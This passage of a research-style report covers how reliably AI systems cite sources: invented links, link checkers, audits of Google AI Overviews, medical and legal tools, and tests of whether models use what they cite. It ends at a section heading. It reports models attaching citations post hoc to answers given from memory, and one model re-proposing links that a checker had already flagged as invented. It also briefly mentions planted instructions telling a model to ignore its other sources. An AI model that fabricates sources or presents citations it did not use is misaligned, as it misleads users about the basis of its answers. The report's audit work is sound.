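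The test may be harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the researchers removed a fabricated reference that had appeared in print, so a suitable real paper may not always exist. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, and later models may do better.

### Links to pages that may never have existed

Web search reduces invented citations but doesn't always eliminate them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked about 23,000 links that ten systems with web search gave in answers to 100 research questions. When a page failed to load, they looked for its address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted the page as real but dead if the archive had a copy from any date, and counted the address as invented if it had none. They did not count pages that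 blocked their software, because most of those pages are live.

By this test, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. When dead pages are included, the share of links that failed ranged from 5.4% to 18.5% across systems.

Because the archive is incomplete, the test counts a real page as invented if the page disappeared before it was archived. The test can also count an invented address as dead if it happens to match an archived page. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, partly because they left out links whose status was unclear. But missing archive copies push the estimate up, so the true rate of invented links could be lower than they report.

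A study of real conversations gives a rough idea of how often the archive test wrongly labels links as invented. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, ran a similar test on conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Of the cited links that came from the search tool, the test labelled 0.3% to 2.0% as invented, depending on the platform. A model can hardly have made up an address that a search tool gave it, so many of these were probably real pages missing from the archive. On ChatGPT, the test flagged 2.0% of links from search results but only 1.0% of other cited links. Errors on this scale could account for much of the 3% at the bottom of Rao and colleagues' range, but not for the 13% at the top.

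Rao and colleagues also compared deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, with models that do a simpler search. The two agents invented 10.7% of their links, while the eight search models invented 4.8%. This difference mostly reflects Gemini's agent rather than agents in general, because it produced nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

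The number of links a model gave was a poor guide to their quality. Gemini's agent gave the most links, 113 per question, and had the highest rate of invented links. In a second test, on questions from 32 fields, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and 8.5% of them failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 and 4.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28 and had the highest failure rate, 9.4%.

### Giving models a link checker

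Rao and colleagues tested whether models could repair their own links using urlhealth, an 83-line program they wrote that labels a link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. Three models had access to the program while answering 435 questions and could replace bad links before finishing.

| Model | Failed links without urlhealth | Failed links with urlhealth | Links left as "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
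| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the final failure rates are probably too low. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's final links as dead and another 1.8% as probably invented, which would put its failure rate above 1%. Rao and colleagues also opened 600 "unknown" links from an earlier run in a real browser and found 11% dead. At that rate, the unknown links would add one or two percentage points to each model's failure rate.

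The repair also depends on the model acting on what the program reports. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano called urlhealth but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. In its final answers, 7.5% of links were not live, and 48 invented addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. A developer could avoid this problem by having software, rather than the model, mark or remove the bad links.

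### Academic search tools

Some academic search tools already use software in this way. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the Singapore Management University library, describes a typical design. The model cites retrieved papers by label, as in OpenAI's guide. If a label matches none of those papers, a script rejects the draft and the model has to write the answer again.

Tay tested 50 references from each of two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, with an automated reference checker. The checker matched 93 of the 100, though 14 of those had small errors such as a wrong year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay looked them up by hand and found that all were real. Some lacked an identifier, and others had a slightly different title in another version of the paper.

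Tay calls this a small, informal test. Even if the 100 references were a random sample, finding no fabrications would be consistent with a true fabrication rate of up to about 3%. The design is a stronger reason for confidence, because a nonexistent paper could get in mainly through the index. If someone publishes a fake record and the index picks it up, the script will accept it as a retrieved paper.

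The seven false alarms also point to a problem with enforcing a citation requirement automatically. When nearly all references are real, even a fairly accurate checker can raise more false alarms than true ones. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a set of 2,526 references for testing such checkers, the machine-learning conference ICLR screened its 2026 submissions automatically and reported a significant false-positive rate. A failed check is a good reason for a person to look up the reference, but it doesn't prove that someone invented it.

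A reference can also pass every check that it exists and still not support the claim. Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and other tool calls GPT-5.4 could make while it researched a report. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of its links that worked stayed above 92%, but the share of cited claims that the linked pages supported fell from 79% to 17%.

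## Audits of whether cited pages support the answers

When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make more searches, nearly all its links still worked, but the cited pages no longer supported most of its cited claims. An audit can detect this by comparing a product's answers with the pages they cite.

### Recall and precision

Suppose an AI system answers a question about welded aluminium with 10 claims and 12 citations. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. If 6 of the 10 claims are, recall is 60%. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. If 9 of the 12 citations do, precision is 75%. The 9 supporting citations can cover only 6 claims because some claims have more than one citation.

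Precision alone rewards a system for citing less, as does the soundness ratio that Rasheed and colleagues propose. Recall alone rewards citing too much, because a system that attaches every page it found to every sentence may score highly even though an engineer who clicks on a link will often find nothing relevant.

Some audits instead report the share of answers in which every claim is supported, which gives a much lower figure. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked the summaries written by Google's Gemini model that appear above search results. They found that 89.0% of individual claims were supported, but only 41.9% of the overviews had every claim supported.

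### How a judge model decides

Large audits involve too many comparisons to make by hand, so they use a judge model, which receives a claim and the source text and returns a verdict. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used a public judge called HallOumi to check AI Overviews on health questions. They treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and split it into sentences. They also split each cited page into overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens, because whole pages were often too long for the judge. A sentence passed if the judge gave at least one window a 50% or higher probability of supporting it, and a statement passed if at least half its factual sentences did. This rule is lenient towards long statements, since a bullet point with one supported and one unsupported sentence passes.

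HallOumi judged 47.1% of the cited statements to be supported. To estimate its errors, two people checked 100 statements themselves. They found 67 supported, and HallOumi had accepted 51 of these, so its sensitivity was 76.1%. It had rejected 30 of the other 33, so its specificity was 90.9%. The judge's "supported" pile should therefore contain about 76% of the truly supported statements and 9% of the unsupported ones, and a standard formula works back to the true share:

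corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The corrected estimate is 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The uncorrected figure has a far narrower interval, 46.1% to 48.2%, because it comes from 12,175 statements, but that interval doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the 100 statements that people checked, so thousands more machine verdicts would hardly reduce it.

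People and AI judges sometimes disagree about what counts as support. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with two physicians on 300 cited medical claims and found 91.3% agreement. Most of the disagreements involved a small inference. In one example, the source advised against a drug for patients with an eGFR, a measure of kidney function, below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose change. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. If support means that the cited text alone establishes the claim, GPT-5.5's stricter judgment is more defensible here, because a warning about values below 30 doesn't establish the right dose at 72.

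### Oumi's audit of Google's AI Overviews

The best-known audit of this kind is an analysis that The New York Times requested from Oumi, an AI start-up, and published in April 2026. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI built for testing models. It ran them in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Software took a screenshot of each AI overview, converted it to text and collected the linked sources. Oumi then used GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly, and HallOumi++, an unreleased successor to HallOumi, to check whether the sources supported each claim.

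The newspaper's article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two rounds. The share of correct answers that the links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Oumi found that 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported. The October figures imply about 54% for Gemini 2 (63% of 85%), so the more accurate system gave fewer answers that a reader could confirm from the links.

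The cited pages supported 67% of individual claims. The share of whole overviews that pass is lower because an overview fails if even one minor claim is unsupported. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of support, about 66% of overviews with four claims would pass, but only 43% of those with eight. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews than Gemini 2, the added length could explain part of the rise in the failure rate from 37% to 56%.

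Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports a further objection, that the study used one AI to grade another.

Oumi replied that Google prefers its own corrected version of SimpleQA, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. Errors in the answer key also affect measurements of support much less than measurements of accuracy, because a judge can compare a claim with a web page without knowing the benchmark's answer.

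The objection about realistic searches is stronger. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of its older models had answered wrongly. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that this makes the error rate higher than it would be on easier questions. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid" but defended testing the product through its ordinary interface, since outsiders have no better access.

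On the use of AI judges, Oumi replied that people had checked a sample of the verdicts and that it had used the resulting error rates to put a range around its results. It gives a small example of 25 accurate overviews, on which HallOumi made no false-positive judgements and about 3% false-negative ones. If every claim has to pass, a judge that wrongly rejected 3% of supported claims would fail about a quarter of fully supported overviews with ten claims each. Agnoli and colleagues found a much higher rate for the public version of HallOumi, which wrongly rejected 16 of 67 supported statements, though on different questions and longer texts.

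A bigger limitation in practice is that Oumi gave the judge only the linked passage from each source, not the whole page. Many of Google's links lead to a particular passage, and Oumi analysed only overviews in which every link was of this kind and its software could find the passage. If a link led to the strength table in an aluminium data sheet and the note on welding came two paragraphs later, a claim about welding would count as unsupported. The 56% figure is therefore a reasonable guide for someone who reads only the linked passage, but probably too high for someone who reads the whole page.

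Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building models such as HallOumi, and it offers readers of its audit write-up free credits to try the platform. Outsiders cannot rerun the audit with the same judge because Oumi has not released HallOumi++. The two academic audits are useful partly because they examined the same Google product with other methods.

### Three audits of one product

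Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews by entering trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, from September 16 to 18, 2026.

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overviews collected | February 2026 (second round) | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
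| Questions | Short factual questions | Trending searches | Health questions, often long |
| Text given to the judge | Linked passages | Full pages | Full pages, in windows |
| Links that can support a claim | Any in the overview | Any in the overview | Only those attached to the statement |
| Claims or statements supported | 67% | 89.0% | 47.1% (56.7% corrected) |

The results for health differ most. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 94.8% of claims in health overviews passed, the highest share of any topic. That figure comes from only 74 overviews of trending searches, whereas the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's circumstances. The rule for which links count probably also affects the results. If a data sheet supports an overview's first sentence and a welding guide supports its second, but the links are swapped, both sentences pass when any link in the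 overview counts and fail when only the attached link does. The stricter rule is the relevant one for an engineer who clicks the link beside a claim.

Xu and colleagues also accepted looser wording. Their 89.0% includes the 4.4% of claims that the cited pages supported only in broader or less specific terms. Without these, the share is 84.6%. Most of the 11.0% that failed were claims that no cited page mentioned. Cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the page it cited described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

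However, some of these failures were not Google's, because the researchers did not read social media pages. Overviews that cited at least one such page contained 60% of the claims marked as contradicted or missing. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the failure rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

In this audit, people agreed with 98 of the judge's 100 sampled verdicts, including all 60 that marked a claim as failing in some way. But the sample had only 20 verdicts of each type, and agreement on all 20 is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 14% for that type.

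None of the percentages in the table measures the share of all statements in the overviews that citations supported. In the health audit, another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Adding these to the 12,175 cited statements that the judge could score lowers the supported share from 56.7% to about 40%.

### Search and deep research products

Audits of several companies' products show how much results vary between products. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search and deep research products and reported results as of August 27, 2025. They recorded each answer as two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks the sources that each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that a judge model found to support it.

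Citation accuracy, which is the same as precision, is the number of squares marked in both grids divided by the number of citations. In the worked example, 4 of an answer's 7 citations are accurate, for a score of 57%. Thoroughness divides the same 4 by the number of supporting pairs the answer could have cited, which is 10, for a score of 40%. Thoroughness differs from recall because a claim with one good citation still lowers the score if three other listed sources would also have supported it.

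The summary gives a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy across systems. OpenAI's GPT-5 deep research agent scored highest, at 79.1%, followed by the agents from You.com (72.3%), Microsoft's Copilot (62.1%) and Perplexity (58.0%). Google's Gemini agent scored 50.3% in the table of results, although the text gives 40.3%. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31.4%, which is below the stated range and less than half the deep research agent's score. Buyers therefore can't judge a product's citation accuracy just from the model it uses.

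Citation precision can also be respectable when sources support very few of an answer's statements. For Perplexity's agent, 97.5% of the statements relevant to the question had no support from any listed source. The agent gave only about one citation for every five statements, so its 58.0% precision covers a small part of each answer. The two figures are still hard to reconcile, because they imply three or four accurate citations per answer but almost no supported relevant statements. That is possible only if nearly all the accurate citations were on statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

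Errors by the judge may contribute to such oddities. On 100 comparisons, its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with people's, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. At that level of agreement, the gap between 31% and 79% is probably real, but the one between 58% and 62% may not be. The companies have updated their products since August 2025, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

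### Medicine and law

Medicine has the longest series of audits. It began with SourceCheckup, a Stanford pipeline that generates medical questions, collects a model's answers, splits them into statements and checks each statement against the cited sources. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) used it to test versions of GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro, and found that its verdicts on whether sources supported the statements matched the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time.

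The later version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models and 800 questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support from the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its responses lacked full support.

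These two kinds of percentage are easy to confuse. Xu and colleagues appear to cite the finding as 50% to 90% of *statements*, which would make the models look far worse. Both SourceCheckup versions tested models that companies have long since replaced.

Newer models can do better under a stricter test. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, where the judge saw only the attached quotations, GPT-5-mini fully supported 78.3% of its claims and GPT-5.4 75.6%, about twice the share for Claude Opus 5. With the better quotations the researchers found, GPT-5-mini reached 92.8%, only about eight points above Claude. The models therefore differed much more in how well they quoted than in whether the guidelines contained evidence for their claims. A page-level audit would have missed most of this difference. The test was easier in one respect, because the models answered from four guidelines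 instead of the open web.

Sometimes a reference names one paper but its identifier leads to another. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash used web search to write 270 cardiology reviews with 8,050 references in total. Problems appeared in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. In 77% of the errors, the reference had a valid identifier from PubMed, an index of medical papers, but it belonged to a different article. Only 0.6% of the errors were outright fabrications. An audit that follows the identifier would compare the claim with the wrong paper and mark it unsupported, even if the named paper supports it.

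In law, the main audit is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a Stanford-led study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues. In 2024, the researchers put more than 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. People graded the answers, so the study didn't rely on judge models, but this limited the number of questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4.

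The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. This definition suits lawyers, who can get into trouble for either error and whom courts have sanctioned for invented citations. But it means the study's hallucination rates of 17% to 33% can't be compared with the shares found unsupported in the medical audits, which do not test whether a claim is true. The study also tested early versions of the products.

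### Why accuracy and support can move apart

Accuracy and support can move in opposite directions in Oumi's results because they measure different things. Oumi scored accuracy on the answer to the question and support on every claim in the overview. If a model gives the right yield strength for 6061-T6 and adds three unsourced remarks about its uses, its support score falls but its accuracy score stays the same. A newer model could easily score higher on accuracy and lower on support just by adding more detail.

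Models can also answer correctly from memory and attach a page that says something different or doesn't address the point. In the health audit, how well the links supported an overview was essentially unrelated to its score on criteria written by physicians (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the answers may come mainly from what Gemini learned in training, that Google may add the links afterwards, or that the web pages may be out of date, but they cannot tell which explanation is right. On shorter questions the correlation was 0.06, still too weak for a reader to use good citations as a sign of a good answer.

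An answer can also be wrong when the cited page is right. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's overview linked to the organisation's own list, which included Ma, but stated that there was no record of his entry. The system had retrieved the right page, and the model misreported it. The link is very useful in such cases because readers can find the error by opening the page.

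### What the auditor cannot see

An auditor sees an answer and its links, but not the text the system received. Oumi had to assume that Gemini received the linked passages along with each page's title and address, but acknowledges that Gemini may have used other parts of those pages, or sources that Google never displayed. A verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" therefore doesn't establish whether the model used the page or invented the claim.

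Pages also change between the answer and the audit. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, only 48.2% of claims passed for topics that Google classes as climate, which were mostly weather searches. The overviews gave temperatures and chances of rain from live data, and the numbers had changed by the time the software read the cited pages, often hours or days later. A stored copy of what the system retrieved would solve this, but only the company can keep one.

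A support audit does not test whether the source is reliable. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, testing reliability in health would mean checking a source's study design, its date and the population it covers. In law, an overruled court decision may support a claim word for word and still mislead a client.

Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked Germain first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that never took place. A day later, Google listed Germain first and cited the win, a false claim that a support audit would have passed because the blog post supported it.

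## Interventions that show whether the model used the source it cites

Suppose a model learned in training that the film *Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1977. When a user asks about the film, the model writes "1977" from memory and cites a retrieved passage that gives the same year. The citation would pass a support audit whether or not the model had used the passage. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change the retrieved text or something inside the model and see whether the answer or the citation changes too.

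Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a citation to reflect where a statement came from. The system must have retrieved the document, and the document must support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. A post-rationalised citation meets only the first two. Two tests follow from this definition. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant text, the citation should not change.

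### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. They copied a short phrase from one of the model's cited statements, added it to a document that gave no evidence for the statement, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if they had picked the document at random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

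Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary. Citations moved in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The figure of one in seven comes from the Wikipedia results.

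Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same test without the planted words as a control. This matters most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited such a passage somewhere in its new answer 100% of the time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so the planted words did not raise the rate. Counting only citations for the claim in question lowers the rate with planted words to between 11% and 20%.

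The one-in-seven figure shows that citations can follow matching words, but the model's original citation of the Ledger passage may still have been accurate. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that cites the cartoon passage once it contains the planted words could just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained with such rewards from the same Qwen model. None improved measurably, and one did 3 points worse on the web-page questions. The study could probably have detected a change of 7 points but not one of 2. It also gave every agent the same passages, so the agents might behave differently when they search for themselves.

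A page's presentation can affect how often newer models cite it. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took 113 pairs of pages that GPT-5.4 had found in its own searches. The two pages in each pair seemed to support the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair both as plain prose and with headings and lists, and had the model write its final answer again with each version. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average, although the total number of citations didn't rise. The experiment can't show whether the structured version influenced the answer more or only attracted more citation markers. Citations also vary by chance. When the researchers reran a sample of identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed.

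### Replacing a fact and asking again

Changing the fact itself gives more direct evidence of where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) take a number that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. If the new answer contains the false number, the model used the passages, whereas if it contains the original number, the model used its memory.

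The *Smokey and the Bandit* example comes from this experiment. The question was who plays Snowman in the film, and both the passages and Qwen2.5-7B's first answer included the year 1977. The researchers' software then changed 1977 to 1952 in every passage and asked the question again. The model still wrote 1977, named Jerry Reed as the actor, and cited passages 2, 4 and 5. Those passages no longer contained 1977, so the year in the second answer came from the model's memory. This result applies only to the year, and the model may well have taken Reed's name from the passages.

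The same model behaved differently on a question about when Apple made the first iPhone. The software had changed the year in the passages to 1967, and the model answered June 29, 1967, with two citations. The wrong year shows that the model took it from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues asked each of six models 800 questions from ASQA. They excluded numbers that appeared in the question, because the model could read the original number there. They also discarded unclear cases, such as answers that gave neither number.

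| Model | Decided cases | Answered from memory | Memory answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the numbers they gave from memory and to 93% to 98% of those they took from the passages. A reader therefore can learn almost nothing from a citation about whether a number came from memory or from the passages. Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, but size isn't the only factor, because Llama did so at almost twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

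These rates describe what happens when the passages and the model's memory disagree. In the original run, both gave 1977, and either would have been enough to produce the answer. The experiment shows that the model didn't need the passages to write 1977, but not that it ignored them.

### Detecting answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether software could identify these answers without changing the passages and asking again. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random memory answer as more suspicious than a random answer from the passages. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

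A standard support checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on the model. The checker read the edited passages, and none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 memory answers cited a passage that still contained the model's number. Comparing 1977 with 1952 should have caught nearly all of them, but the checker gave the memory answers higher support scores on average than the others. Part of the failure was therefore that a small checker missed changed dates, and the larger judge models used in product audits might do better. Abbas and colleagues instead explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, so the checker finds nothing wrong. That doesn't fit this experiment, but it is a good explanation for ordinary use, where the passages are unedited and even a perfect support checker could not help because they do support the claim.

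The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. If a model confidently predicts 1977 without any passages, it may have used its memory. These methods averaged 0.79 across the six models, but they measure what the model knows, not what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without passages in 220 cases, but it still followed the edited passages in 191 of them.

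The researchers then asked whether a system should warn readers about the answers that their detector found most suspicious. Suppose that missing a memory answer is *c* times as harmful as wrongly flagging a sound one. Each correct flag then saves *c* and each false flag costs 1, so flagging pays only if

share of flags that are correct > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a false flag and a missed memory answer are equally harmful, flagging reduces total harm only when more than half the flags are correct, and the best result for any model was 45%. If a missed memory answer is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 25%. Flagging then reduced total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by at most 7% for the other five models. These reductions are optimistic because the researchers specified which number the detector should examine. When the detector had to choose among all the numbers in an answer from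 Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### How much the rates depend on the test

The measured rates depend heavily on how far the researchers moved the date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B from memory | Qwen2.5-14B from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (main experiment) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an implausible date may be showing good judgement. For example, when the software changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire in the source from 1037 to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest change gives the best estimate of whether the answer came from the source, because a model has little reason to reject a date that is only a few years off.

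The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, sometimes reported the false date but objected to it. For example, it said the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, the planted year, but added that the dates in the passages seemed too high and might be an error. It raised similar objections in about a quarter of its cases. The main results count these cases as answers from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

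An editing mistake also inflated the first results. The software initially changed dates in the text of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore give the year as 2029, and a model that read 2016 in the title would seem to have remembered it. A manual check of 97 cases exposed the mistake. The checkers disagreed with the automatic label on 18 cases, 15 of them for this reason. Correcting the mistake cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

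The method works only when an answer contains a number it can replace, usually a date. About 70% of ASQA answers had one, compared with only 17% to 22% in two other question sets, so the results are weak evidence about claims such as the effect of welding on an alloy. All six models are old by late-2026 standards, and none has more than 14 billion parameters. The trend among the Qwen models suggests that larger models might rely more on memory, but they may also be better at spotting edited passages, so the rate for current products is unknown.

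### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also change the model's internal calculations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

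The strongest early signal came from the name "Uganda", which appeared in both the document and the question. The model's first layers passed information from that word in the document to the same word in the question. The question's wording was identical in both runs, but swapping only the internal values at that word restored or removed the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that affected the citation most. The model therefore seems to choose a citation partly by checking whether the document and the question mention the same thing, and perhaps does this separately from finding the answer.

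If the same mechanism operates in other models, they could cite a data sheet because it mentions 6061-T6, even if they recalled the yield strength from memory. But the experiment made name matching unusually effective. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so checking for "Uganda" was enough to rule them out. A harder test would include a document about Uganda that doesn't name its capital.

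Van Dort and Heuss confirmed that the components they found affect citations. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening a related set removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. On questions with several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents, but only from 0.1% to 2.4%. They studied one model and didn't trace how it produces its answers, so they can't show that answering and citing are separate processes.

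*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a method that might help connect the two. It looks for attention heads (components that carry information between words) that push the model towards the answer in the passages or towards the remembered one, and highlights the words those heads draw on. The method assumes that these heads reliably show which source the model used, which is still a hypothesis. Abbas and colleagues did not test methods of this kind, so their poor detection results don't rule it out.

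### Deleting parts of the source

Another approach is to delete text and see whether the model becomes less likely to write the same statement. The simplest version removes one sentence at a time, which takes a separate run for every sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead delete random sets of sentences, usually 32 to 256 times, and fit an equation to the results:

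log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability that the model writes the original statement, and *b* is a constant. Each *v* is 1 if the corresponding sentence was kept and 0 if it was deleted, and each *w* is that sentence's score. The fitting method sets most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 rounds of deletion were enough to identify the two that mattered most.

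ContextCite can find a source that the model misread. If a model takes a strength from the 6061-T4 row of a data sheet and attributes it to 6061-T6, a search for supporting text may find nothing, but deleting the T4 row should make the wrong claim less likely. ContextCite also ranked planted instructions, such as a hidden instruction to ignore everything else, as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

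ContextCite should in principle give every sentence a low score when a model answers from memory. But when Abbas and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.507 at separating memory answers from the rest, which is no better than guessing. They suggest this is because deleting a passage removes evidence without making the model choose between two values. If three passages give the year 1977, deleting one leaves two others, and the model may also remember the year, so the probability of its answer barely changes even if it did read the deleted passage. The comparison covers only one model, and ContextCite was designed for a different task, ranking sentences by influence.

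### Whether provenance matters to the reader

An engineer who needs only a correct yield strength and a source that supports it may not care whether the model used that source. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same sources would support a claim whichever model wrote it. It lists question answering and fact checking as tasks that need only supporting sources. The "According to P, s" test from Rashkin and colleagues likewise does not depend on how the model arrived at the claim.

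A careful reader can also catch the most harmful cases without knowing where the model got the claim. If the cited data sheet gives 240 megapascals and the model writes 276 from memory, the reader can find the error by checking the data sheet.

A source chosen because it agrees with a claim is weaker evidence than one chosen beforehand. Suppose that any given web page has a 90% chance of agreeing with a value the system remembers if the value is right, and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If the system picks one page in advance, agreement is nine times as likely when the value is right as when it is wrong. If it instead searches five independent pages for one that agrees, it will almost certainly find one when the value is right, but it will also find one 41% of the time when the value is wrong (1 − 0.9⁵). Agreement is then only about 2.4 times as likely when the value is right.

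This objection matters most when the pages are of similar quality and the reader sees only the one that agrees with the claim. It matters much less when the source is authoritative, like the manufacturer's data sheet. For ordinary web pages, showing the reader pages that disagree would probably help more than proving which page the model used.

Provenance matters more to the company that runs the system, because it needs to know whether correcting its documents will change the answers. The company can test this with Abbas and colleagues' method, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. It could change 276 to 270 throughout a copy of the data sheet, including the headings, and ask for the yield strength again. If the model answers 270, it is using the document.

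## Records from science and the courts, where citations were already required

Scientific journals and courts required sources long before language models existed. An author can now generate a plausible reference in a second, but checking one still means looking it up. Records from both institutions therefore show how well a citation requirement works when references become easy to produce.

### An audit of 111 million references

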